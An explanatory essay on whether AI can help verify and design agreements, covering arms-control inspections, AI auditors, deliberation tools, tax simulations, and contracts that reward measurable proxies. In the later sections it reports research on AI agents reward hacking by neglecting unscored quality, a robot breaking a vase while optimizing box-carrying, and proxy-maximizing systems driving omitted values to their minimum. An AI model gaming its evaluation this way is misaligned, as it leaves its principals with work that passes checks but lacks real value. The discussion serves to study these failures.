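A country may resist inspections even when inspectors know what to look for. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspecting. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific findings.

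AI could make this problem worse as well as better. A system that can spot a banned training run in a data center's records may also be able to work out how quickly the country could mobilize its computers in a crisis. Daley describes a vicious cycle in which a country that fears this releases less data, its rivals become less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand more access. A confidential auditor could slow this cycle by releasing only an answer, but Daley considers it unproven that the answer can be separated from the secrets well enough when the opponent is a powerful state.

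The history of arms control also suggests that rival states may be reluctant to let a neutral party do the monitoring. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analyzed 99 verification mechanisms in an Uppsala University database covering 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 relied on the parties' own inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

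In agreements among more than two countries, the parties' own inspectors accounted for only 53% of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty for 26%, and existing outside organizations for 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of countries involved, since two can manage mutual inspections but hundreds cannot easily do so. A detailed treaty can contribute several mechanisms to these figures, and none of the mechanisms involved AI. Still, if the pattern holds, the United States and China would be more likely to send their own auditing systems into each other's data centers than to share one.

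An international body would have trouble hiring enough inspectors. Inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI auditors could relieve some of this shortage. The body would also have to keep revising its methods, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997.

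### No AI auditor yet

News searches in December 2026 found no agreement between rival companies or states that used an AI auditor. The closest was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January.

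In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments don't specify that the auditors will be AI systems. For the deterrence condition, the accord may raise the chance of detection, but it sets no penalty, so a company that breaks its promise mainly risks damage to its reputation and any action the government later decides to take.

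The companies may go further. In September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test advanced models before release. Leaders of several AI companies also said that month that development should slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explained that their proposals depended on collaboration and some government regulation.

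Agreements between states are at an earlier stage. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the United States and China decided in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This agreement could be especially hard to check, since AI-enabled weapons are the one category for which Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of serious effort.

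## Institutions: using AI to design and run shared rules

Mike, the fish farmer who stayed out of the pact, could earn more than anyone in it because a deal binds only the people who sign it. A rule can bind everyone who uses the lake. Suppose the local council charges $400 a month to any farm without a working filter. An owner who switches off the filter still gains $299 but now owes $400, so even Mike keeps his on, and nobody has to trust anyone else's promise. The tax on automated jobs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor works the same way.

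In Coasean bargaining, people look for trades under the existing rules, while the council is changing what the owners gain and lose. To do that, it has to find a rule that people will accept, predict how they will respond, and set the charge. Researchers have proposed using AI for all three tasks. But someone still has to choose the rule's goal, and a mistake in that choice can be hard to notice.

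### Wording that a divided group will accept

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts statements of a group's common ground. Its developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups of British adults, usually five at a time, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

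1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks winners from the predicted rankings.
3. The participants rank the winning drafts themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
4. Each participant privately criticizes that statement. The Machine writes revised versions, and the group votes again.

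Tessler and colleagues compared the Machine with human mediators by assigning one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the Machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for their greater length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the Machine would beat a professional.

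The process also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But when a human mediator's statement won the vote, the group converged about as much as with the Machine, so private mediation may matter more than whether a human or the Machine does it. The Machine's clearest advantage is that it takes seconds and could work for far more groups.

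The statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of groups on average, and a text analysis found that their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The schools that compete on exam results could use something like this to word a limit on drilling that teachers and parents would accept. But the Machine's designers built it to maximize endorsement, and it doesn't check facts. If everyone in the group wrongly believed that two hours of drilling a day did no harm, the statement would probably include that error, and no one would correct it in their critique. Tessler and colleagues recommend using the Machine as part of a larger process that includes choosing participants carefully, and they note that citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts.

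### Problems with aiming for endorsement

The voting rule that picks the statements can let a slight majority override everyone else. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best and everyone sees the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins. The Machine's good record with minorities is an average, so it doesn't rule this out.

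Chooi and colleagues would give each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of voters all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to a particular one, that one cannot win. In the example, even 2% of voters could block the insult, because they prefer the other 99% of statements. But this protection depends on what the model drafts. If it wrote 60 insulting statements and 40 neutral ones, voters who objected to the insults could be sure of blocking them only if they made up at least 60% of the total. Chooi and colleagues accept that someone must take care to choose a source of statements that voters find fair.

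A popular statement may also hide a disagreement. "Schools should keep exam practice in balance" might please both a parent who wants more drilling and one who wants less. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that the Machine's rankings can't distinguish common ground that people reasoned their way to from wording that they all merely found acceptable. Flechtner thinks a better test is whether people come to share an understanding of how their reasons bear on the options, even if they still disagree about what to do.

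Vague wording could be a bigger problem in large groups. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check that the model hadn't made up any of the opinions in a summary of 1,000. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage.

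Because people would still have to spend time reading and writing, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Flechtner's experiments are a reason for caution. Groups of five AI agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies, and their conversations were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. But the consistency of their reasons and preferences increased only about 30% as much as in the human assemblies, and the agents started with about a third of the humans' range of views. In a small follow-up, giving the agents contrasting personas drawn from real participants' answers widened the range of views but did not improve consistency. These results are stronger evidence against replacing participants than against using AI to mediate between them, since the experiments did not test mediation between people.

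*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Machine, like a mediator in a negotiation, depends on people being honest with it. Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those skeptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

### Trying a rule out before adopting it

A rule can have unintended consequences even when everyone accepts it. Forethought uses the term *charter tech* for tools that help people foresee how a constitution, treaty or company policy will work in practice. Its main example is a "governance dynamics analyser", which would map who can decide what under the written rules, compare the rules with known ways that institutions fail, and simulate attempts to abuse them. It would then suggest safer versions that keep to the drafters' intentions.

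With the layoff pact, for example, such a tool might show that a firm could stay under the 35% limit by moving its automated work to a contractor outside the pact, and the firms could close that loophole before they signed. The same analysis would also help a firm that wanted to find the loophole before the others did. Forethought warns that people could use charter tech to capture institutions or plan coups, and argues for making it widely available so that others can spot the same weaknesses.

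Other researchers use simulated economies to search for good rules as well as test proposed ones. According to *TaxAgent* (2025), an early system called the AI Economist used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adapt simulated workers and a government planner to each other. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both with language models. It simulates up to 100 workers, each with a skill level drawn from US income data and a biography that describes their job and attitudes. The planner proposes tax rates for seven income brackets, the workers adjust their hours, and the planner uses the results to choose new rates. The tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

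The planner did better when it gave people time to adjust. It achieved 90% of the best possible score when it changed the rates every 128 steps, but only 62% when it changed them every 8 steps. Karten and colleagues also report that the planner improved on a standard formula from tax economics.

But the score depends on how the designers chose to weight workers' well-being. They divide each worker's well-being by their pre-tax income and add up the results, so the same gain in well-being counts ten times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $200,000. Many people would agree that gains to the poor should count for more, but a simulation can't establish whether ten times is right. Equal weights might have led to different recommended taxes and an equally impressive score.

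In one version, the workers' well-being also depends on whether a language model rates them as satisfied with the tax. It rated an entrepreneur who earned about $180,000 as satisfied partly because he kept 68% of each additional dollar, above a target of 65%. Karten and colleagues confirmed that the simulated incomes matched the US distribution, but this checks only the starting population, not whether real entrepreneurs would work the same hours under a new tax or be content with it. Comparing predictions with what happens when real rules change would be a better check. Forethought suggests doing this for charter tech with open-source projects and other communities that often revise how they govern themselves.

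### Setting the rules for AI agents

AI agents that trade on people's behalf may eventually have to follow many rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where such agents deal with one another. In one of its examples, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and is paid in a special agent currency, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user.

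A separate currency could also partly insulate the human economy from accidents. Automated trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed too quickly for people to react, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents could cause something similar across a wider range of markets. But no single company or government controls how closely the agents' economy is connected to the human one. Many of them would have to cooperate to insulate the human economy, even though the separate currency is itself meant to help with coordination. Without that cooperation, Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and poorly insulated agent economy to emerge by accident.

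In a "mission economy", markets would direct AI agents' work toward a shared goal. Somebody would have to choose the goal and decide what counts as progress.

The companies that host these markets could influence which agents people use in them. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example of two firms whose agents bargain over a contract. Each firm can use a strong model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool is useful, but it also helps firm 2 take a larger share.

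| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Platform bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

With no rule, the firms end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but produce a higher total. Firm 2 is slightly worse off under the ban than with no rule, so it wouldn't agree to the ban unless firm 1 paid it. A platform can impose the ban without firm 2's agreement, which is the advantage of a rule but also a reason to ask whose interests the platform serves.

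A platform can sometimes get firms to coordinate just by promising money. Suppose two firms' agents need to use the same format, either ordinary language or a structured code. The first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both use language, and the reverse if both use code. Each gets −2 if they don't match. The platform promises to pay 8 to any firm that uses language when the other doesn't. Language is now the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both use it. The platform never has to pay, but by choosing to support language it has decided that the first firm gets the larger payoff.

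Madmon and Tennenholtz then built a larger version from records of bargaining between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, except for one outdated model, raised their total payoff by 11%. If the outdated model had stayed available, the two sides could have settled on a worse result than with no rule at all. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following the recommendation, raised the total by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total.

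The researchers could design these rules because they knew the average payoff from every pairing, which a real platform would have to estimate. The total also covers only the two bargainers, so it would not include harm to their customers or to the company that sells a banned tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the model, but the designer would first have to identify them.

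### How large should a charge be?

The council's charge on the lake didn't have to be precise, because everyone wanted all the filters on and any amount above $299 would have achieved that. A charge is harder to set when some of the harmful activity is worth allowing. The standard answer, from the economist Arthur Pigou, is to charge people the cost of the harm they do to others.

Suppose a dye works produces ten tonnes of waste a month, and each tonne it releases into a river does $65 of damage downstream. Treating the first tonne costs the firm $10, the second $20, and so on up to $100 for the tenth. The firm will treat every tonne that costs it less to treat than to release.

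| Charge per tonne released | Tonnes treated | Treatment cost | Damage downstream | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $650 | $650 |
| $25 | 2 | $30 | $520 | $550 |
| $65 | 6 | $210 | $260 | $470 |
| $105 | 10 | $550 | $0 | $550 |

The total leaves out the charge, which only moves money from the firm to the government. The total is lowest when the charge equals the damage. A charge that is $40 too low or $40 too high wastes $80 a month, even if the meters are accurate and the firm pays every bill. An AI auditor could confirm that the firm had complied with either charge, but somebody would have to measure the damage downstream to discover the mistake.

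### A matchmaker for AI developers

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, applies a corrective charge to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kapelko starts from a model by Tan (2025) in which two companies decide when to launch such a system. If *V* is the system's value, *I* the cost of launching first, π the chance that the launch is safe, *D* the loss each company suffers if it isn't, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second, the expected payoffs are:

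first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Suppose the system is worth $100 billion and has a 50% chance of launching safely. Launching first costs $10 billion, the second company gets 20% of the value, and a disaster would cost each company $100 billion. The first company then expects to lose $20 billion and the second $40 billion. Both would be better off if neither launched, but a company that expects its rival to launch would rather be first. A larger disaster doesn't discourage racing, because each company suffers the same loss whoever causes it. With these figures, the companies race at a loss whenever the system is worth between $33 billion and $150 billion, a range Tan calls the "Suicide Region".

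Kapelko's remedy is a voluntary organization that pairs companies to share computing power, data and research that doesn't affect their direct competition. If two companies at an earlier stage had systems worth $20 billion each, and sharing would raise both values by 10%, the total gain would be $4 billion. They might not make this deal on their own, because finding what to share, negotiating the rights and checking compliance could cost more than $4 billion. The organization would do this work cheaply and charge them a fee.

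The fee covers the danger that the deal creates by speeding up both companies. If values grow by 20% a year, a 10% jump brings each launch forward by about half a year, and Kapelko's formula adds these together to get about one lost year of safety research. If a year of that research lowers the chance of disaster by three percentage points, losing it costs 3% of $100 billion, or $3 billion. The companies pay this fee and keep $0.5 billion each. A company that later went around the matchmaker would save its $1.5 billion half of the fee but could lose access to future deals. With these figures, that threat deters a company only if it expects more than three further deals. Kapelko expects the gains from sharing to be much larger relative to the fee, which would make the threat stronger.

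The matchmaker spends the fees on alignment research to make a safe launch more likely. With the figures above, the range in which companies race at a loss disappears once the chance of a safe launch reaches about 97%. Kapelko argues that being first then loses its strategic advantage, but the payoff formulas do not seem to support this. If a launch were certain to be safe and the system were worth $100 billion, the first company would get $70 billion and the second $20 billion, so they would still race. The plan could make the race much less dangerous, but it's less clear that it would make racing unprofitable.

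It also depends on a good estimate of the harm. If a disaster would really cost $1,000 billion, the correct fee in the example is $30 billion, and the companies should not make the deal. A matchmaker that still used the $100 billion figure would charge $3 billion and approve the deal. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure this harm and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon emissions.

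The plan also assumes that the research makes AI safer without making it much more capable. Work that helps people understand a model may also help them improve it. Kapelko proves that if too much of the research has this effect, arranging more deals cannot make the plan work. The matchmaker would therefore fund only projects whose results had a low correlation with general AI capabilities. Kapelko argues that even if this screening worked badly, the money would be no worse targeted than today's funding for alignment research. But today's funders don't also arrange deals that speed up AI development, so a failed matchmaker could leave the world in more danger than no matchmaker at all.

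The plan would have to begin well before any company was close to launching, and a government program could ignore it. Kapelko wants participants to vote on the fee and how to spend the money, or delegate their votes to experts, and to publish every decision. The companies that pay the fee would therefore help choose the estimate of harm behind it, and a low estimate would save them money. Outsiders could see the estimate, but they could not check it against damage already happening, as the people downstream from the dye works could.

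## Why an agreement can fail when its terms are proxies

The agreements that worked in earlier examples covered things people could count, such as filters on a lake or drivers' hours. When Wyse and colleagues had language models write contracts in code, the software could enforce them because it logged every move and every chip. Much of what people want from a school or a prison leaves no such record, and an agreement about the parts that are recorded can make the rest worse.

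### What contracts leave out

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists several reasons why real contracts fall short of this. People can't think of everything, and extra terms cost money to draft and enforce. A contract also can't usefully depend on facts that no outsider can check or that nobody can describe clearly enough.

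Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years into the deal, the one that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but the mine can name a high price because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive.

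A contract can cover the countable parts of a service in detail and still leave room to cut quality elsewhere, as private prisons show. According to Hart, governments' contracts with these prisons cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail, but leave large gaps on the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap guards who don't know how to handle violence. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude in *The Proper Scope of Government* that private contractors typically have too strong an incentive to cut costs, because they ignore the effect on quality that the contract can't cover. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. He expects the problem to be smaller for schools and hospitals, where people who notice poor quality can go elsewhere.

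*Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* explains that a contract cannot directly enforce behavior that the parties can't prove to a third party such as a court. In theory, the parties can get around this if they both know the truth and only the court doesn't. Suppose the mine's pay depends on its costs. Under a procedure that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed in 1999, the mine's manager states a cost, say $60 a tonne, and the plant can challenge it. If the plant says the real cost is $40, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer to sell at $50. If the cost really is $40, the manager will accept, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If it really is $60, the manager will refuse, and the plant must pay a fine too. Neither lying nor challenging falsely is worthwhile, so the court never has to find out the cost.

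Hart knew of nobody who had used such a procedure, and he took this as a sign that people are not fully rational. AI delegates might find the procedure easier to follow, so they could perhaps extend agreements to some facts that courts can't check. But the procedure only reveals what both parties already know, so it can't establish, for example, how much algebra a pupil will remember at thirty.

Norms fill some of the remaining gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a worker and a robot, each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she breaks it. The robot, rewarded only for boxes, knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms as the worker does.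 This would make agreements between AI delegates less likely to fail, but the norm about vases works partly because anyone can see when a vase is broken.

### When a reward for good work does harm

Rewarding only the measurable part of a job can be worse than not rewarding performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting with a dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

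In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides their effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the measure is exact, the best reward for another hour of the measured task is

*a* = *B*₁ − *dB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of another hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work the extra hour displaces. If an hour of exam practice is worth $30 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth $40 an hour, the school should pay a bonus of $10. If the other teaching is worth $80 an hour, the bonus becomes −$10, so the school should discourage exam practice even though it is useful in itself.

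In the extreme case, the worker can switch freely between the two tasks, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all of the worker's effort to it and leaves the employer with nothing of value. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task, so is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. This willingness depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people enjoy working up to a point and will do some work without a bonus.

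The theory would explain why commercial building contracts often reward finishing on time while home renovation contracts rarely do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, but a homeowner who paid extra for speed might get a careless job. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own sales staff instead of independent representatives.

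Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same model to AI agents. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluators don't score. They also expect the unscored share to grow as agents gain tools, because evaluators have to check how tools work together as well as how the agent uses each one. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 32 aspects to check, and an agent with 100 tools has at least 2,575. With three checks per tool, evaluators would cover about 92% of the aspects for the first agent but only 12% for the second. This prediction assumes that resources for checking grow more slowly than the number of pairs, which might not hold if AI evaluators are cheap.

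An employer can weaken a harmful reward by changing how it pays people. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Firms in a race have a harder problem, because their reward comes from customers, who choose based on what they can see. If parents choose schools by exam results, a school could pay all its teachers a fixed salary and still have to hire more of them to drill pupils for exams.

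### Two tutoring firms

Suppose two tutoring firms each spend 10 hours a month with every pupil, divided between exam practice (*m* hours) and helping the pupil understand the subject (*u* hours). Parents see only practice test scores, which depend entirely on *m*. The real value of the tutoring is √(*m* · *u*), so neither activity has any value without the other.

Parents choose the firm with the higher scores. A firm that moves an hour from practice to understanding loses customers, so both firms spend all 10 hours on practice, and the tutoring is worth √(10 × 0) = 0. An even split would be worth √(5 × 5) = 5, the most that 10 hours can produce. The table shows how different agreements would change this result.

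| Arrangement | Exam practice (*m*) | Understanding (*u*) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Five hours of each, with both verifiable | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus for the firms' combined *m* | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 5 on *m*, freed hours go to *u* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cap of 5 on *m*, firms cut the freed hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If an auditor can verify both kinds of work, the firms can agree to do five hours of each. If the auditor can verify only exam practice, they might base the agreement on that, perhaps with a joint fund that pays them both according to their combined practice hours. They could negotiate this at no cost, keep every promise and pass every inspection, and the tutoring would still be worth nothing. Better monitoring would not help, because it would only make the firms follow the wrong terms more closely.

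The square root makes the race harmful in this example. If the tutoring were worth the average of *m* and *u*, every way of dividing the 10 hours would be worth 5 and the race would do no harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves part of this result more generally. Suppose several features of the world compete for the same resources, and an AI system maximizes a proxy that leaves some of them out. If the process converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level.

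Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this isn't always bad, because the lowest level may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be large. But Neth shows that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if some omitted feature is so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Understanding is such a feature in the tutoring example. Many real services probably have one too, but someone has to make the case for each service.

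### Exam drilling and engagement feeds

Whether an agreement can help depends on why people rely on the proxy. Sometimes everyone knows the proxy does harm and uses it only because the others do. The head teachers who want less exam drilling but can't cut it alone may be in this position. To find out, someone could ask each of them whether they would prefer every school in town, including their own, to drill less.

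Some might say no, perhaps because their weakest pupils pass only by drilling. The clearest cases involve cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography pupils the answers to statewide tests in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Schools can agree to ban cheating without a theory of education, but they need to know something about how pupils learn before they can agree on how much drilling to allow.

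Social media feeds that maximize engagement can look like the same kind of trap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that a feed designed for clicks may make people less engaged with the network in the long run, as Facebook had acknowledged. If every platform knows that clickbait wears people out but would lose out by dropping it alone, the platforms could agree to drop it together.

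However, keeping people on a platform for years is also a proxy. The value of an hour on a feed depends on whether it left the user better informed, or less lonely, than they would have been if they had done something else. The platform can't observe this, and often the user can't either. An agreement between platforms would have to use a stand-in, such as survey answers, and the platforms would then design their feeds to get good answers. A shared standard could even make a mistake harder to discover, because there would be no platform doing something different to compare against.

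Better measurement could help with that, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about what the target should be. One parent may want a school to get her son into medical school, so for her the exam grade is close to the goal itself. Another may want his daughter to love books. They could learn everything about how both children's lives turned out and still disagree about which school had done better. Similarly, some people want political arguments in their feed and others want photographs of their friends.

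Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a coherent measure of social welfare can't rest only on individuals' own assessments of how well off they are. People also have to decide collectively which values to pursue. A pact to limit drilling would favor the parent who wants their child to love books, so the town would need a fair way to decide on the pact as well as an auditor. The town might do better to let schools differ and let parents choose among them, as long as this didn't start another race.

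### Agreeing to hold back

The most convincing reply to these difficulties is that an agreement can limit the proxy and leave people free to pursue the target in their own ways. Limits on the computing power used to train AI systems are an example.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a reason why this might work. An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it, which requires a measure, or by restricting the activities that compete with it. For example, they think many offices ban personal phone calls partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on the time spent on calls. In their model, an employer should impose more restrictions when a worker's performance is harder to measure, which may partly explain why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules.

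A cap can work well without being exact. If the tutoring firms use all the freed time to teach understanding, a cap of five hours on exam practice makes the service worth √(5 × 5) = 5. A cap of two or eight hours makes it worth √(2 × 8) = 4, so a cap that is off by three hours still achieves 80% of the maximum. The auditor doesn't have to measure understanding, and nobody needs to know the formula.

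In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give this idea formal support for a single AI system pursuing a fixed objective that only approximates what its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes of data. The designer might have to describe millions or billions of such outcomes, since any particular one would probably turn out to be unattainable.

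Much less information is enough if the designer restrains the system. Marklund and colleagues show that when a system has to stay close to a default behavior that is harmless but not very useful, even a tiny amount of information about the designer's preferences can be enough to improve on the default. They call this "Goldilocks' Law" because the system has to optimize by the right amount.

The theorem shows that a suitable amount exists, but not how to find it, and the improvement may be very small. It also assumes a harmless default to stay close to. Firms that agree to a cap early in a race may have one, but firms that have spent years pushing a proxy to its limit would first have to work out what to go back to.

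### What a cap still requires

In the tutoring example, a cap is worth nothing unless the firms spend some of the time it frees on understanding. Parents can't see how much time a firm spends on understanding, so a firm can send its tutors home after five hours of exam practice, keep the same scores as before the cut, and charge less. Its rival then has to do the same. The cap has replaced a race for higher scores with a race for lower prices, and the tutoring is worth √(5 × 0) = 0. If the firms spent just one of the five freed hours on understanding, the tutoring would be worth √5, or about 2.2.

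To prevent these cuts, the agreement could also require 10 hours with each pupil, which an auditor could check from timetables. This wouldn't ensure that tutors used the extra time well. A person on a fixed salary might do so because they like teaching, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. In Wang and Huang's model, an AI tutor would do so only to the extent that it had adopted the principal's real goal rather than just pursuing a high score.

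Competition may also move to another proxy. Firms that can no longer compete on exam practice might spend the time on glossy progress reports, or relabel the practice. The parties would have to notice each new form of competition and agree on another cap, while the firms looked for something else that parents could see.

A cap also helps only if people have already pursued the proxy too far. If only exam practice mattered, so that the tutoring was worth *m*, a cap of five hours would cut its worth from 10 to 5. Neth describes a cautious strategy called "chill optimization", in which people pursue a proxy while things seem to be improving and stop when they start to get worse. People using it need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are.

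Neth acknowledges that even this can be hard to know, because the effects may be delayed or the change may have another cause. If a town's schools cut back on drilling this year, their pupils' later results might not be available for five years, and a new curriculum could also have affected those results by then. Introducing the cap in some towns before others would make its effect easier to isolate. Researchers could then compare the pupils on something the schools hadn't been competing on, such as an unannounced test. The towns would have to be far enough apart that their schools didn't compete for the same pupils.

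## Whether AI can measure what economies now miss

The man with a bad back could not tell whether exercises or massage would leave him better off in five years, partly because nobody had followed enough earlier patients for that long. An AI interviewer could call 20,000 of them, talk to each for half an hour about pain, work and sleep, and compare people whose backs had been about equally bad at the start. The calls would take 10,000 hours, which is a year's work for five people. Fitter patients may have chosen the exercises, so assigning treatments at random would be better still, but the missing measure seems possible to get, though expensive.

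Schools could benefit similarly. An inspector reads a handful of essays, while an AI system could read everything a pupil wrote in six years and check whether the pupil still used in June what they had learned in October. If economies rely on proxies mainly because better measures cost too much, AI might remove that reason.

### What a ranking leaves out

Long interviews help only if they record the right things. Prices and ratings record what people chose, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of options does not show why someone holds it. A person who puts career ahead of friends produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Written statements hold more information, but they can also be slogans. "Family Values" may be a considered view about child welfare, or it may only show which side someone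 is on.

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both with "thick" models of value, which put some structure on what counts as a value without deciding which values people should have. Such a model would separate what a person cares about for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. It would also record their reasons, how their values support each other, and what they would consider an improvement.

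A ranking of schools shows only that the mother who wants her son to get into medical school prefers the one with better grades. A thick record might show that she wants him to have a career looking after people, and that she would be sorry if he got the grades but came to hate biology. She might then accept a limit on exam drilling, even though her ranking suggests she would oppose it.

The most developed method they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to, because of the Bible. When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they considered, for example, whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person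 would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm combined these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This is encouraging for towns where parents disagree about what schools are for. But it shows only that people accept the process, not that the interviews recorded their values accurately. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what a user wanted from what the model suggested and the user accepted. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Even a perfect record of what parents want from a school would not show whether the school had provided it.

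### Cheap to do, expensive to check

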